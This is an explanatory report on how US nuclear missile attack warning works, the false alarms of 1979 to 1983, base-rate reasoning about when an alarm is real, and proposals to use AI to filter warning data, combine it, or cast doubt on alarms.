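# AI and Human Judgement in Nuclear Early Warning

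## How missile attack warning works, and when an alarm should be believed

Nuclear early warning means detecting a nuclear attack before the weapons land and judging within minutes whether the attack is real. The United States began in the 1950s with a line of radars around the Arctic Circle that searched for Soviet bombers. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, and the bomber radars could not detect it. The US Air Force finished a set of missile-detecting radars in 1961 and began launching infrared satellites in the 1970s (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). Missile-detecting radars and infrared satellites still do most of the detecting.

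Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. Tactical warning is notice that an adversary has launched missiles or that an attack is under way. Strategic warning is notice from intelligence that an adversary is preparing an attack. However, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, also use "strategic warning" for warning from satellites and radars, which the US Air Force and Congress have usually classed as tactical.

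Once a tactical warning arrives, someone has to make an attack assessment, which is a judgement of whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the aim as "timely, unambiguous warning", with enough information on the attack's size and intent for leaders to choose a response. The assessment must be quick partly because of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected and before it lands. Bomber crews also need a few minutes to take off.

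The system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a miss is a failure to report a real attack.

### One launch, minute by minute

The most detailed public accounts of the warning chain date from the 1980s, after a run of false alarms led Congress to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the equipment and procedures for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, estimates how long each step takes. Much about the present system is still classified, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they filled some gaps by inference, but the order of events appears not to have changed.

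A large missile burns its motors for several hundred seconds, and an infrared satellite can detect the heat from space. The system compares the heat signature with those of missiles it has recorded before. In Marsh's reconstruction, a "quick look" report flags the event within about 30 seconds, and a fuller report over the next minute and a half gives the launch point and direction. Computers at the satellite's ground station process the signal, an operator there checks the result, and a message goes to the command posts. If several satellites have detected the launch, the software tries to merge their reports into one message. This is a simple case of sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one track, classification or verdict. The system then takes about 30 seconds to label the event a threat or no threat.

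Radar, the next check, tracks the missile's body by bouncing radio waves off it rather than sensing heat, so a flash of sunlight that sets off a false alarm on an infrared satellite should not appear on radar. Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two sensor types using different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, both report an attack before anyone believes it. Marsh put the gap between the system's first evaluation and radar detection at three to seven minutes, depending on the trajectory, since a missile on a low, flattened path takes longer to come into the radar's view. Radar confirmation therefore arrives between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. Today the satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, and the main early warning radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, according to Cortino and Murphy.

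The data come together at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command whose warning centre in the 1980s was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its commander judges whether North America is under threat and states a level of confidence in that judgement. Marsh describes two levels, low and high, and says high confidence requires confirmation by more than one type of sensor. The assessment goes to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The commander who judges whether an attack is real is separate from the commander who responds to it. Hart and Goldwater found no one who disagreed with this separation, but noted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

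The time the president then has to decide depends on where the missile came from and how long a retaliatory launch takes. Marsh allowed at least three minutes for encrypting the order, decrypting and checking it, and getting crews to unlock and fire. She thought six minutes was more realistic, given the shock and confusion a real order would cause. Her figures, in minutes, are as follows.

| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
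|---|---|---|
| Flight time assumed | 30 | 12 |
| Radar confirmation, after launch | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| Left for the president, if launching takes 3 | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| Left for the president, if launching takes 6 | 14 to 18 | 0 |

These estimates are generous, because Marsh assumed working communications until impact and no equipment failures in the launch system, and the table leaves out most of the time that officers spend conferring. A submarine close to the coast can also cut the flight time well below twelve minutes; Marsh gave a range of four to fifteen. A president who insists on radar confirmation of a submarine-launched attack may therefore have no chance to launch before impact. On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning about a supposed submarine launch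 off Oregon. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts while the slower land-based missiles were still in flight, so the full system might work for only a short part of the half hour.

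Accounts differ on how strictly the two-sensor requirement applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. *Defensive Watch* (1985), written by a serving Air Force officer for Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence". Marsh expected the commander to bring in senior officers, and if necessary the president, on a low-confidence assessment while still waiting for radar data. The requirement therefore seems to determine when confidence is high more than whether anyone may act. Marsh used "launch on warning" only for firing on a low-confidence assessment. She called firing after both sensor types had confirmed the attack "launch under attack", and described it as US policy at the time. Both are launch on warning in the wider sense, because the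 retaliatory missiles leave before the attack lands.

Among the other nuclear-armed states, Russia has the system closest to the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast, ageing networks that link hundreds of ground, air and space nodes to a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan concentrate their command hubs near their political centres, which raises the worry that one failure could disable much at once.

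### How analysts sort alarms

Most of what the sensors pick up is harmless, but test launches and natural phenomena can resemble an attack. In 1983, sunlight reflected off cloud tops set off a Soviet satellite alarm, as Gulf News noted in *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Software does the first sorting, using a detection threshold that engineers set. When the processed data exceed this threshold, for instance because they show a large heat signature or a ballistic path, the software issues an alert and assigns it a level.

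People then look for explanations other than an attack. In the 1980s NORAD's command director called the sensor sites at once to ask whether their equipment showed the same thing. Radar operators gave their confidence in the report along with the data. If a site had nothing on its displays, the fault probably lay in the computers or lines between the site and Cheyenne Mountain, and staff began to trace it. Inside the mountain, one cell compared the detection with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space, another looked for solar activity, and an intelligence cell might know that the Soviet Union had scheduled a test.

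The telephone calls are valuable because they bypass the central computers. When exercise data entered NORAD's system in November 1979 and made the screens show a mass attack, staff at the radar sites could report that they had detected no missiles. Such a check depends on provenance, the record of which sensor or source supplied each part of an assessment. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars that detect submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts, so an officer in Nebraska or at the Pentagon could compare the raw data with NORAD's version. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed only its processed results to the other posts.

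Calls to the sites also work against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. Marsh strongly emphasized the role of the people at each step, whom she called the "man-in-the-loop". In stricter modern usage, a human in the loop must approve an action before it is taken, so an operator who only watches the data does not qualify.

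While the checks run, the command posts confer, and there are three levels of conference. Any of the four posts can call a missile display conference, which connects the duty officers. If NORAD's commander finds a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts preliminary steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, and Marsh wrote in 1985 that this was still so.

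The senators counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 78 more that evaluated possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 that evaluated possible threats. Marsh later obtained NORAD's figures for seven full years.

| Year | Missile display conferences, routine | Missile display conferences, possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
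|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and six higher-grade conferences. Nearly every case ended at the lowest level. A declassified memorandum at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes one such case. An operator's error led a satellite station in Australia to transmit test data as real. The test team recognised the mistake, and the matter ended with an internal missile display conference.

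Possible-threat conferences rose from 43 to 255 a year, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference. The count depends partly on the threshold officers set, and its growth does not show that attack became more likely.

She was probably also wrong to write that the sensor site had no indication of a launch in any of the six threat assessment conferences. Hart and Goldwater list the causes of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980, and two of them began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one fanned out over Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) told the national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call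 on Missile Warning*. The other two came from the exercise data of November 1979 and a faulty computer chip in June 1980. Calling the radar site exposes a bad chip, but it does much less to settle an alarm that starts with a real missile, because then the site has a real track and the doubt is about where the missile is going.

### What a threshold can and cannot do

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system must be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overburdening people with irrelevant information, and that "achieving this balance is a continuing problem". An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 for ordinary background and 4 for launches, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If readings above 2 trigger an alert, about 2.3% of background readings cause false alerts and 2.3% of launches are missed. Lowering the threshold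 to 1 reduces missed launches to about 0.1%, but 16% of background readings then cause false alerts. Raising it to 3 reduces false alerts to about 0.1% of background readings, but 16% of launches are then missed.

Marsh described the same conflict in the decision to retaliate, where the two errors are failing to retaliate against a real attack and retaliating when there was none. She argued that lowering the probability of one error always raises that of the other, which is true for fixed equipment. If a better sensor moved the average for launches from 4 to 6, a threshold of 3 would keep false alarms and misses at about 0.1% each. Only improvements like this, in the sensors or in the analysis of their data, can reduce both errors together.

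Small percentages can still mean many alerts. At a threshold of 3, a sensor that took a thousand independent readings of background an hour would raise more than one false alert an hour. Warning systems therefore add further layers of filtering. A filter is a rule or learned model that discards or ranks data before a person sees them, and a threshold is the simplest kind. Each added filter can create a blind spot, a kind of event that a warning system cannot detect or has been set to ignore.

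### When an alarm should be believed

Whether an alarm should be believed depends on the base rate, meaning how likely an attack is in a given period before any sensor reports one. This is true even for a system that detects 99% of attacks and rarely raises a false alarm.

Take some invented figures. Attacks have a chance of 1 in 10 million per hour. False alarms occur once in 10,000 hours, or roughly every fourteen months. The system detects 99% of attacks. In 10 million hours, which is about 1,140 years, one would expect one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

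$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-7}}{0.99 \times 10^{-7} + 10^{-4}} \approx 0.001$$

So the alarm is real about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 per hour and nothing about the equipment changes:

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-4}}{0.99 \times 10^{-4} + 10^{-4}} \approx 0.5$$

The same alarm, from the same satellite with the same display, is now real about half the time.

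In both cases, the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900, the ratio of 0.99 to 1 in 10,000. The starting odds differ, and they come from strategic warning and political judgement. Nobody can measure them, because no nuclear missile attack has taken place. Two officers who trust the sensors equally can therefore have estimates of the danger that differ a thousandfold, and no amount of sensor testing will settle their disagreement.

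In the peacetime case, reducing false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real far more than improving detection does. Raising detection from 99% to 100% leaves that chance at about 0.1%, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to about 1%. A report from a second sensor multiplies the odds again, provided that the two reports don't have a common cause, meaning a single fault or event that makes supposedly independent channels fail together.

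The invented false-alarm rate is close to the historical rate of six threat assessment conferences in seven years, or about one every 10,200 hours. In 1983 duty officers held a missile display conference, the lower grade, to discuss a possible threat every 34 hours on average. With the same peacetime base rate, only about one in 300,000 of these would involve a real attack, so an officer in one is right to expect that no attack is under way.

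The crisis calculation assumes that false alarms stay as rare as in peacetime, which is doubtful. Crises bring more military activity for the sensors to pick up, and Marsh warned that the system's complexity may amplify mistakes when forces are on alert. If false alarms became five times as frequent, an alarm in a crisis would be real about 17% of the time instead of half, and a president could not know which figure applied.

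How likely an alarm must be to be real before anyone acts on it also depends on the proposed action. Acting makes sense when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm the action would then prevent, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do. If the chance that it is real is 0.1%, the action must prevent about a thousand times as much harm as a mistake would do. Telling bomber crews to start their engines can pass that test, because crews can shut the engines down again and commanders can recall bombers even after takeoff. Hart and Goldwater called starting the engines "a prudent step" in June 1980, even though the alarm that prompted it was false. Commanders cannot recall a launched missile, and launching in error would start a nuclear war. Even a 50% chance that the alarm is real would not justify a launch for anyone who thinks that war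 would be worse than losing the missiles on the ground.

### Errors from too much data and from too little

Too much data causes mistakes partly by wearing down attention. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, a Defense Department memorandum, now at the National Security Archive, raised the concern that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" in the handling of false alerts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Base rates make this complacency hard to cure, because anyone who assumes that an alarm of the lowest grade is false will nearly always be right.

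Extra data can also conflict. Marsh noted that if a satellite and a radar placed the same launch at different points, the system might display two launches, and that debris could make four or five missiles look like thirty. Bowsher testified that the command posts' computers did not process data identically, so two posts could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later.

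The duty officers of June 1980 recognised the bad data within minutes, but "an air of confusion" followed while they searched for its source. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come in just before it.

Marsh argued that a massive launch is comparatively easy to recognise because so many detections at once strongly indicate a real attack. A single missile is much harder to recognise, especially one launched from the sea, which leaves the least time to gather more evidence. The commander can either wait for the radar, which reduces the president's time to decide, or report with low confidence and leave the president to decide on evidence from one sensor.

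Some attacks may produce no data until very late. In 1985 the radars along the US coasts did not reach far enough out to give adequate warning of aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Soviet bombers and cruise missiles could slip through the gaps between them. The warning centre's screens would have shown nothing unusual during an attack by that route.

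## The case for AI that filters and combines warning data

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that sensors collect more data than people can read, and that much of it never reaches the officers who need it. US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces, has made this argument most prominently. General Anthony Cotton (2024), who led the command at the time, said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that AI could process "vast amounts of data" and allow better-informed and more timely decisions. He complained that incompatible data formats and slow approval of new systems kept his staff from making full use of their data, and that people still entered some of it by hand. Leaders might then have to decide on incomplete or contradictory information.

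A month later he told an audience in Washington that AI could help people sort through "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*. His example was intelligence and surveillance material, so the remark applies more to strategic warning than to detecting a launch.

Supporters usually also promise that people will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). That recommendation would still allow AI to help detect launches. Some Chinese academics whom Saalman cites also expect AI to make early warning more reliable.

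The case for AI also rests on the shortage of time. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) identifies combining early-warning data as a promising use of AI. On this view, software that compares reports from radars, satellites and intelligence sources faster would leave more of the president's few minutes for judgement.

### More sensors and more false tracks

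There are few public figures on how much data the warning system handles. C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, reported in January 2024 that Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents each month. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile launch. These false alarms are probably false tracks, meaning moving spots that software has mistaken for missiles, rather than warnings that reach senior commanders.

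John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that better sensors make the problem worse. A sensor that can detect a dimmer missile also picks up dimmer fires and reflections. Stengel's company sells software to deal with this, but his point follows from how detection thresholds work.

The United States is also adding satellites through its Space Development Agency, which is building a "tracking layer" in low orbit in batches called tranches. L3Harris (2025), one of the contractors, reported that five of its missile-tracking satellites reached orbit in February 2024 and that it was building 16 more for Tranche 1. Northrop Grumman is to build 18 infrared satellites for Tranche 3, according to SatNews (2025). These figures cover only two contractors' orders, not the whole constellation.

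The new satellites matter more because the Space Force plans to end a separate programme to watch the polar regions. ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman delivers sensor for missile-warning satellite as Pentagon cancels program* quotes budget documents that justify the decision by the coverage expected from satellites in low and medium orbits. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one place in minutes, so several may have to follow the same missile in turn, and software has to combine their detections into one track.

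### From a heat signal to a scored alert

Early warning has used automation since the first missile-detecting radars. Hays notes that those radars relied on automatic signal processing to pick possible launches out of cluttered returns, and that the infrared satellites of the 1970s recognised missile plumes automatically. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), present systems still use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Engineers write the rules, and the same input always produces the same output. A machine-learning model instead derives its criteria from examples, which makes it useful where the patterns are too many or too subtle for anyone to write down.

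An AI system that filters warning data would first reject clutter such as fires, sunlit clouds and debris. A simple threshold uses only brightness, whereas a learned model can combine several features, such as how a spot brightens over a few seconds, which wavelengths it emits and whether it moves. The model may therefore give quite different scores to a reflection and a missile that are equally bright. This can reduce both false alarms and missed missiles, which changing the threshold cannot do.

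The software then links the remaining detections into tracks. It predicts where each object should appear in the next scan and looks for a detection near that point. This is easy for one missile but much harder for ten objects flying close together, because there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten detections in one scan with ten in the next. A wrong pairing can make one launch appear as two on the display, or two appear as one. No person could compare the possibilities in seconds. However, conventional algorithms can find the best pairing quickly without machine learning, so the advantage of newer AI over existing software is less clear here than in rejecting clutter.

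The software then classifies the track by comparing its speed, altitude and burn time with those of known rockets and estimating how likely each type is. It might find, for example, a 70% chance that the object is a satellite launcher and a 30% chance that it is a long-range missile. It would then search intelligence data for anything relevant, such as an announced space launch or a scheduled exercise. In the 1980s, separate teams of people inside Cheyenne Mountain did much of this matching.

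Finally, the system presents an alert with a score. A score of 90% ought to mean that about nine in ten alerts with that score are real. That proportion depends on the base rate of real attacks as well as on the sensors, so designers must either build in a guess at the base rate or score only how strongly the data favour an attack over a false alarm and leave people to account for the base rate. An officer who does not know which kind of score they are seeing could misread it badly.

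### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

The clearest public description of what the Pentagon wants from such software is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, says existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects, follow emerging threats and keep models of those threats current. It wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports.

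The unit requires data to appear on a display or in a query within five seconds of arriving, and aims for two. The time is measured from when data reach the software, so it excludes the time a satellite needs to observe a launch and the minutes before a missile comes into a radar's view.

The data rates are lower than the unit's phrase "massive streams" suggests. The normal load is about 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly that of a single high-definition video stream, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes a minute, or 170 to 250 times as much. The low normal rate suggests that other systems would process most of the sensor data before it reached the engine, although the unit does not state this. If so, the engine could not recover a faint signal that an earlier filter had discarded. An attack or a major exercise could plausibly cause a burst, so the engine might face its heaviest load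 when an error would do the most harm.

The Defense Innovation Unit requires every output to come with transparent reasoning, a confidence score and data provenance. With provenance, an officer could see, for example, that three reports of a launch came from one satellite and should count as one. Provenance could also have exposed the exercise data of November 1979, if the software had labelled them correctly. The unit also requires documentation that lets the government evaluate the algorithms and their training and test data. It does not define what a confidence score should measure.

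Companies must support three ways of handling alerts, which the unit calls "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In common usage, an analyst in the loop reviews each alert before it goes further, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. An automated workflow sends the alert straight to other machines, and the unit asks for connections that could drive automated command-and-control systems. Whoever deployed the engine would choose among the three. In a 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, Strategic Command promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. If "informing" covers attack assessment, that promise would rule out the automated option for nuclear warning.

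The unit describes the engine as a tool for "space and missile threats". Military Times presented it as a tool for missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which incoming weapons to target with scarce interceptors. The same functions would suit nuclear warning, but that is not a stated purpose, so the engine's use there is an inference.

The unit had apparently not announced an award by early October 2026, about two weeks after the deadline. Companies are to demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment, so early results may show little about how well it works on real warning data. A successful prototype could still lead to a production contract without further competition.

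### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

Northrop Grumman has developed a narrower tool, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, for the Space-Based Infrared System. The software, which the company trained on real-world data, compares each track with profiles of proven characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude, and flags any track that does not resemble a missile. Engineers would add new profiles as other countries changed their weapons. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the tool was meant to remove false tracks without misclassifying any real missile, and that an operator would make the final decision.

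According to Reim, the algorithms reduce false missile tracks from the system's high-orbit satellites by 80%. If there were five real launches in a month, at 1,200 false tracks per launch, crews would have to dismiss 6,000 false tracks, or about one every seven minutes. An 80% reduction would leave 1,200, or one every 36 minutes, and raise the chance that any given track was real from about 0.08% to 0.4%.

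That would save operators a lot of attention if the software hides the rejected tracks. But Stengel described the system as showing the operator a doubtful track with the advice that it did not look like a missile, which suggests a smaller saving. The operator would then have as many tracks as before and would save time only by trusting the advice. Neither account gives the number of real missiles that the software wrongly marked as false, and the 80% figure could be the same whether it missed none or one in a hundred.

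Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it entered service. In September 2025 a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing missile-warning data. Space Operations Command said this software improved speed and accuracy. It is unclear whether it includes Northrop's algorithms.

### The cost of refusing AI

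The supporters' best argument is that without AI, people still discard warning data, and may do so less carefully. Staff who cannot read everything will skip something. Engineers can reduce the load by raising the threshold for an alert, but the system will then miss more launches. More sensitive sensors produce more clutter, which increases the pressure to raise the threshold. A model that distinguished launches from clutter more accurately would let engineers keep the threshold low without overwhelming the crew. Supporters therefore argue that critics should compare AI's risk of missing an attack with that of an overloaded crew, not a crew that reads everything.

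Refusing to use AI this way could also make human judgement more hurried. An operator who spends time dismissing clutter or tracing bad data has less time to think about an ambiguous track. That lost time would matter most if a nearby submarine launched a missile, because the president would have the least time to decide. Supporters could fairly argue that a provenance record on every alert would have shortened the search for the source of the bad data in June 1980.

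The harm from overloading crews is hard to establish. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a crew missing a missile launch because it had too much to read, and crews evidently cope with thousands of incidents a month now. There is also no public comparison of the miss rates of overloaded crews and learned models. The argument is more convincing about the future, because the new satellites will add to crews' work without giving them more time before a missile arrives.

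### What is in use, and what is only planned

The public evidence supports very different degrees of confidence about each use.

| Status | Use | What is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded | Rule-based detection of launches and trajectories | In service for decades, with people validating the results |
| Fielded | Pathfinder, a data-fusion tool at NORAD | Combines data from more than 300 sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner |
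| Tested | Algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in clutter | Experiments by the US Missile Defense Agency, according to Hays |
| Developed, service use unconfirmed | Northrop Grumman's false-track software | Claimed 80% reduction in false tracks |
| Requested | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Requirements published, no known award |
| Inferred | A learned model that scores whether a nuclear attack is real | No public evidence of use |

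Pathfinder is the closest thing supporters have to a working example. It combines military, commercial and government data that had previously stayed in separate systems, which prevented NORAD from forming a complete picture. Mishra and Reiner write that combining the data has let operators assess threats faster, but they give no measurements. Showing many kinds of sensor data on a common display also falls short of judging whether a nuclear attack is under way.

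Analysts disagree about how quickly the rest will follow. Mishra and Reiner conclude that adoption is gaining momentum. They contrast the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, which did not mention AI, with Strategic Command's 2025 statement that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued in the same direction, speaking of using "data advantage" to gain "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

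Scharre and Depp (2026), however, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. The two assessments are compatible, since Mishra and Reiner rely largely on one command's stated intentions while Scharre and Depp compare priorities across the whole department. The comparison of priorities is probably the better guide to what will enter service soon.

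AI could still affect nuclear warning without being part of a nuclear programme. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis in operations in Iran. Officers judging whether an adversary is preparing a nuclear attack may draw on reports from similar tools. Cotton called for research into this "indirect integration", unexpected behaviour by AI models, and errors that cascade from one model to another.

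## The case for using AI only to check alarms and find faults

An intermediate position would allow AI in early warning to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, but its output could never be enough to confirm an attack. No single author appears to have proposed this whole rule. It combines proposals for AI that would find faults or advise restraint with the demand for meaningful human control, the first of the five principles in Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

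The rule treats confirming and doubting an alarm differently because mistakes in each have different consequences. Software that wrongly confirms an attack could lead to an irreversible launch. If it wrongly casts doubt on an alarm, officers can still see the alarm and overrule the doubt, provided the software cannot hide the alarm. The rule would therefore let software add a warning that the satellite may be faulty, but not remove the alarm before a person saw it.

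### Faulty sensors and corrupted messages

Engineers can find a faulty sensor by training a model on long records of its temperature, voltages, background readings and message timing from when it worked properly. The model predicts each new reading from the others, and the software flags the sensor if its readings stay far from the predictions. For example, if every part of a satellite's image brightens at the same instant, the likely cause is a fault in the detector rather than a missile.

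In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) suggest that AI that detects failures in a warning system might also show how to repair them. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) considers this use of AI especially valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

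Early warning systems have rarely failed, so a model would have few failures to learn from. Training it on normal operation avoids that shortage. But a real attack would also look abnormal, so a model that flagged everything unusual would cast doubt on a real warning. Engineers would have to limit it to signs that a fault produces and an attack does not, such as a failing power supply or a missile count at the command post that differs from the count at the radar site. Even correctly finding a fault does not rule out an attack, because a failing sensor can still detect a real launch.

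Much of the work of detecting corrupted messages needs no AI. A sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents, and the receiver can repeat the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way, perhaps because of a faulty component like the chip that failed in June 1980. However, a checksum would probably have passed the exercise data of November 1979, which were misleading but undamaged. The receiver could also compare the message with reports from other sites. Simple written rules can do much of that too, so a learned model is worth adding only for inconsistencies too subtle for a rule.

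### Comparing a launch with recorded signatures

Warning software already compares heat signatures with recorded ones. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI could compare a suspected launch with known missile launches from the same location. The software would line up the recordings at ignition and measure how much the new event's brightness differs from that of each earlier launch, second by second. Suppose the missiles at a site always dim after 60 seconds, when the first stage burns out. A sunlit cloud might be as bright as the missile but would be unlikely to dim at that moment. If the brightness didn't drop, officers would have a specific reason to doubt the alarm.

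Checking for a change at 60 seconds means waiting 60 seconds. Observing for longer makes the comparison more reliable but leaves leaders less time to decide.

A mismatch can also mean that the missile is new. Hruby and Miller note that engineers may have to simulate the signatures of newer or less tested missiles from physical models of how their fuel burns. If the simulation is wrong, a real missile will look like a false alarm. A mismatch should therefore count less as evidence of a false alarm when the suspected launch comes from a country with new missiles.

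A good match shows at most that the object is a missile of a known type. A test launch would match just as well as an attack. Agahi points out that recognising a genuine threat takes political and military context that AI may lack. Hruby and Miller would use a match to help validate a warning. Under the stricter rule, officers could note the match but not count it as the second sensor report needed for high confidence.

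### A second opinion that the alarm is false

The most ambitious proposal is in Sankaran (2019), *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. He distinguishes the stress of having too much information and too little time from the fear of causing mass death by mistake. He thinks the warning system already handles information overload fairly well, so more AI would bring only small gains there. He would instead build an algorithm that could give leaders compelling evidence that an alert was false, even when they were terrified of an attack.

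Sankaran's argument draws on two officers who acted on instinct in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a satellite warning as false partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended against raising American readiness when parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert during a NATO exercise. A declassified US review called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Petrov's case supports the proposal better, because an algorithm trained on false launch alerts would have been little help to Perroots, who was dealing with reports of Soviet military activity.

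Russia has a human version of this check, according to Hruby and Miller. When its system registers a launch, it sends the leadership an automated warning. A duty officer reports through a separate channel and, if they suspect an error, can argue that the system should stop passing on the warning.

Sankaran proposes using past false alerts and system failures as training data. But every past alert of a nuclear attack was false, so a model trained only on those could score 100% by calling every alert false. That score would not measure whether the model could recognise an attack. Engineers would have to add simulated attacks, and the model's advice would then depend on how realistic they were.

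Past incidents would be more useful as a list of questions to check during an alarm, such as whether anyone is running an exercise, whether the sun is at an angle that produces reflections, and whether the other country has announced a test. Software could search for answers in seconds and show its evidence, and an officer could then telephone a radar site to check. That would be safer than a verdict, with no evidence shown, from a system designed to produce arguments for one side.

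Even a tool restricted to casting doubt would provide some confirmation whenever it found nothing wrong. Suppose it casts doubt on 80% of false alarms and 5% of real attacks, and that an alarm in a crisis is real half the time, as in the earlier example. If the tool casts doubt, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 6%. If it finds no reason for doubt, the chance rises:

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{no doubt}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

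When a useful checker finds no fault with an alarm, officers will become more certain that the alarm is real, and they would be right to if they knew the tool's error rates. The rule cannot prevent this, but it can stop them from counting the absence of doubt as a second sensor report.

### How Hruby and Miller rate each function

Hruby and Miller rate possible uses of AI by their benefit, risk and effect on strategic stability, which here means how much a use would reduce the pressure to strike first or build more weapons.

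| Function | Main benefit | Risk | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication | Detects cyberattacks and reroutes messages | Lowest | Probably stabilising |
| Decision support | Gives leaders a fuller picture and more options | Relatively low, if people validate the analysis | Probably stabilising |
| Early warning with existing sensors | Combines data faster and may leave more time | Errors from sparse training data | Probably stabilising if managed |
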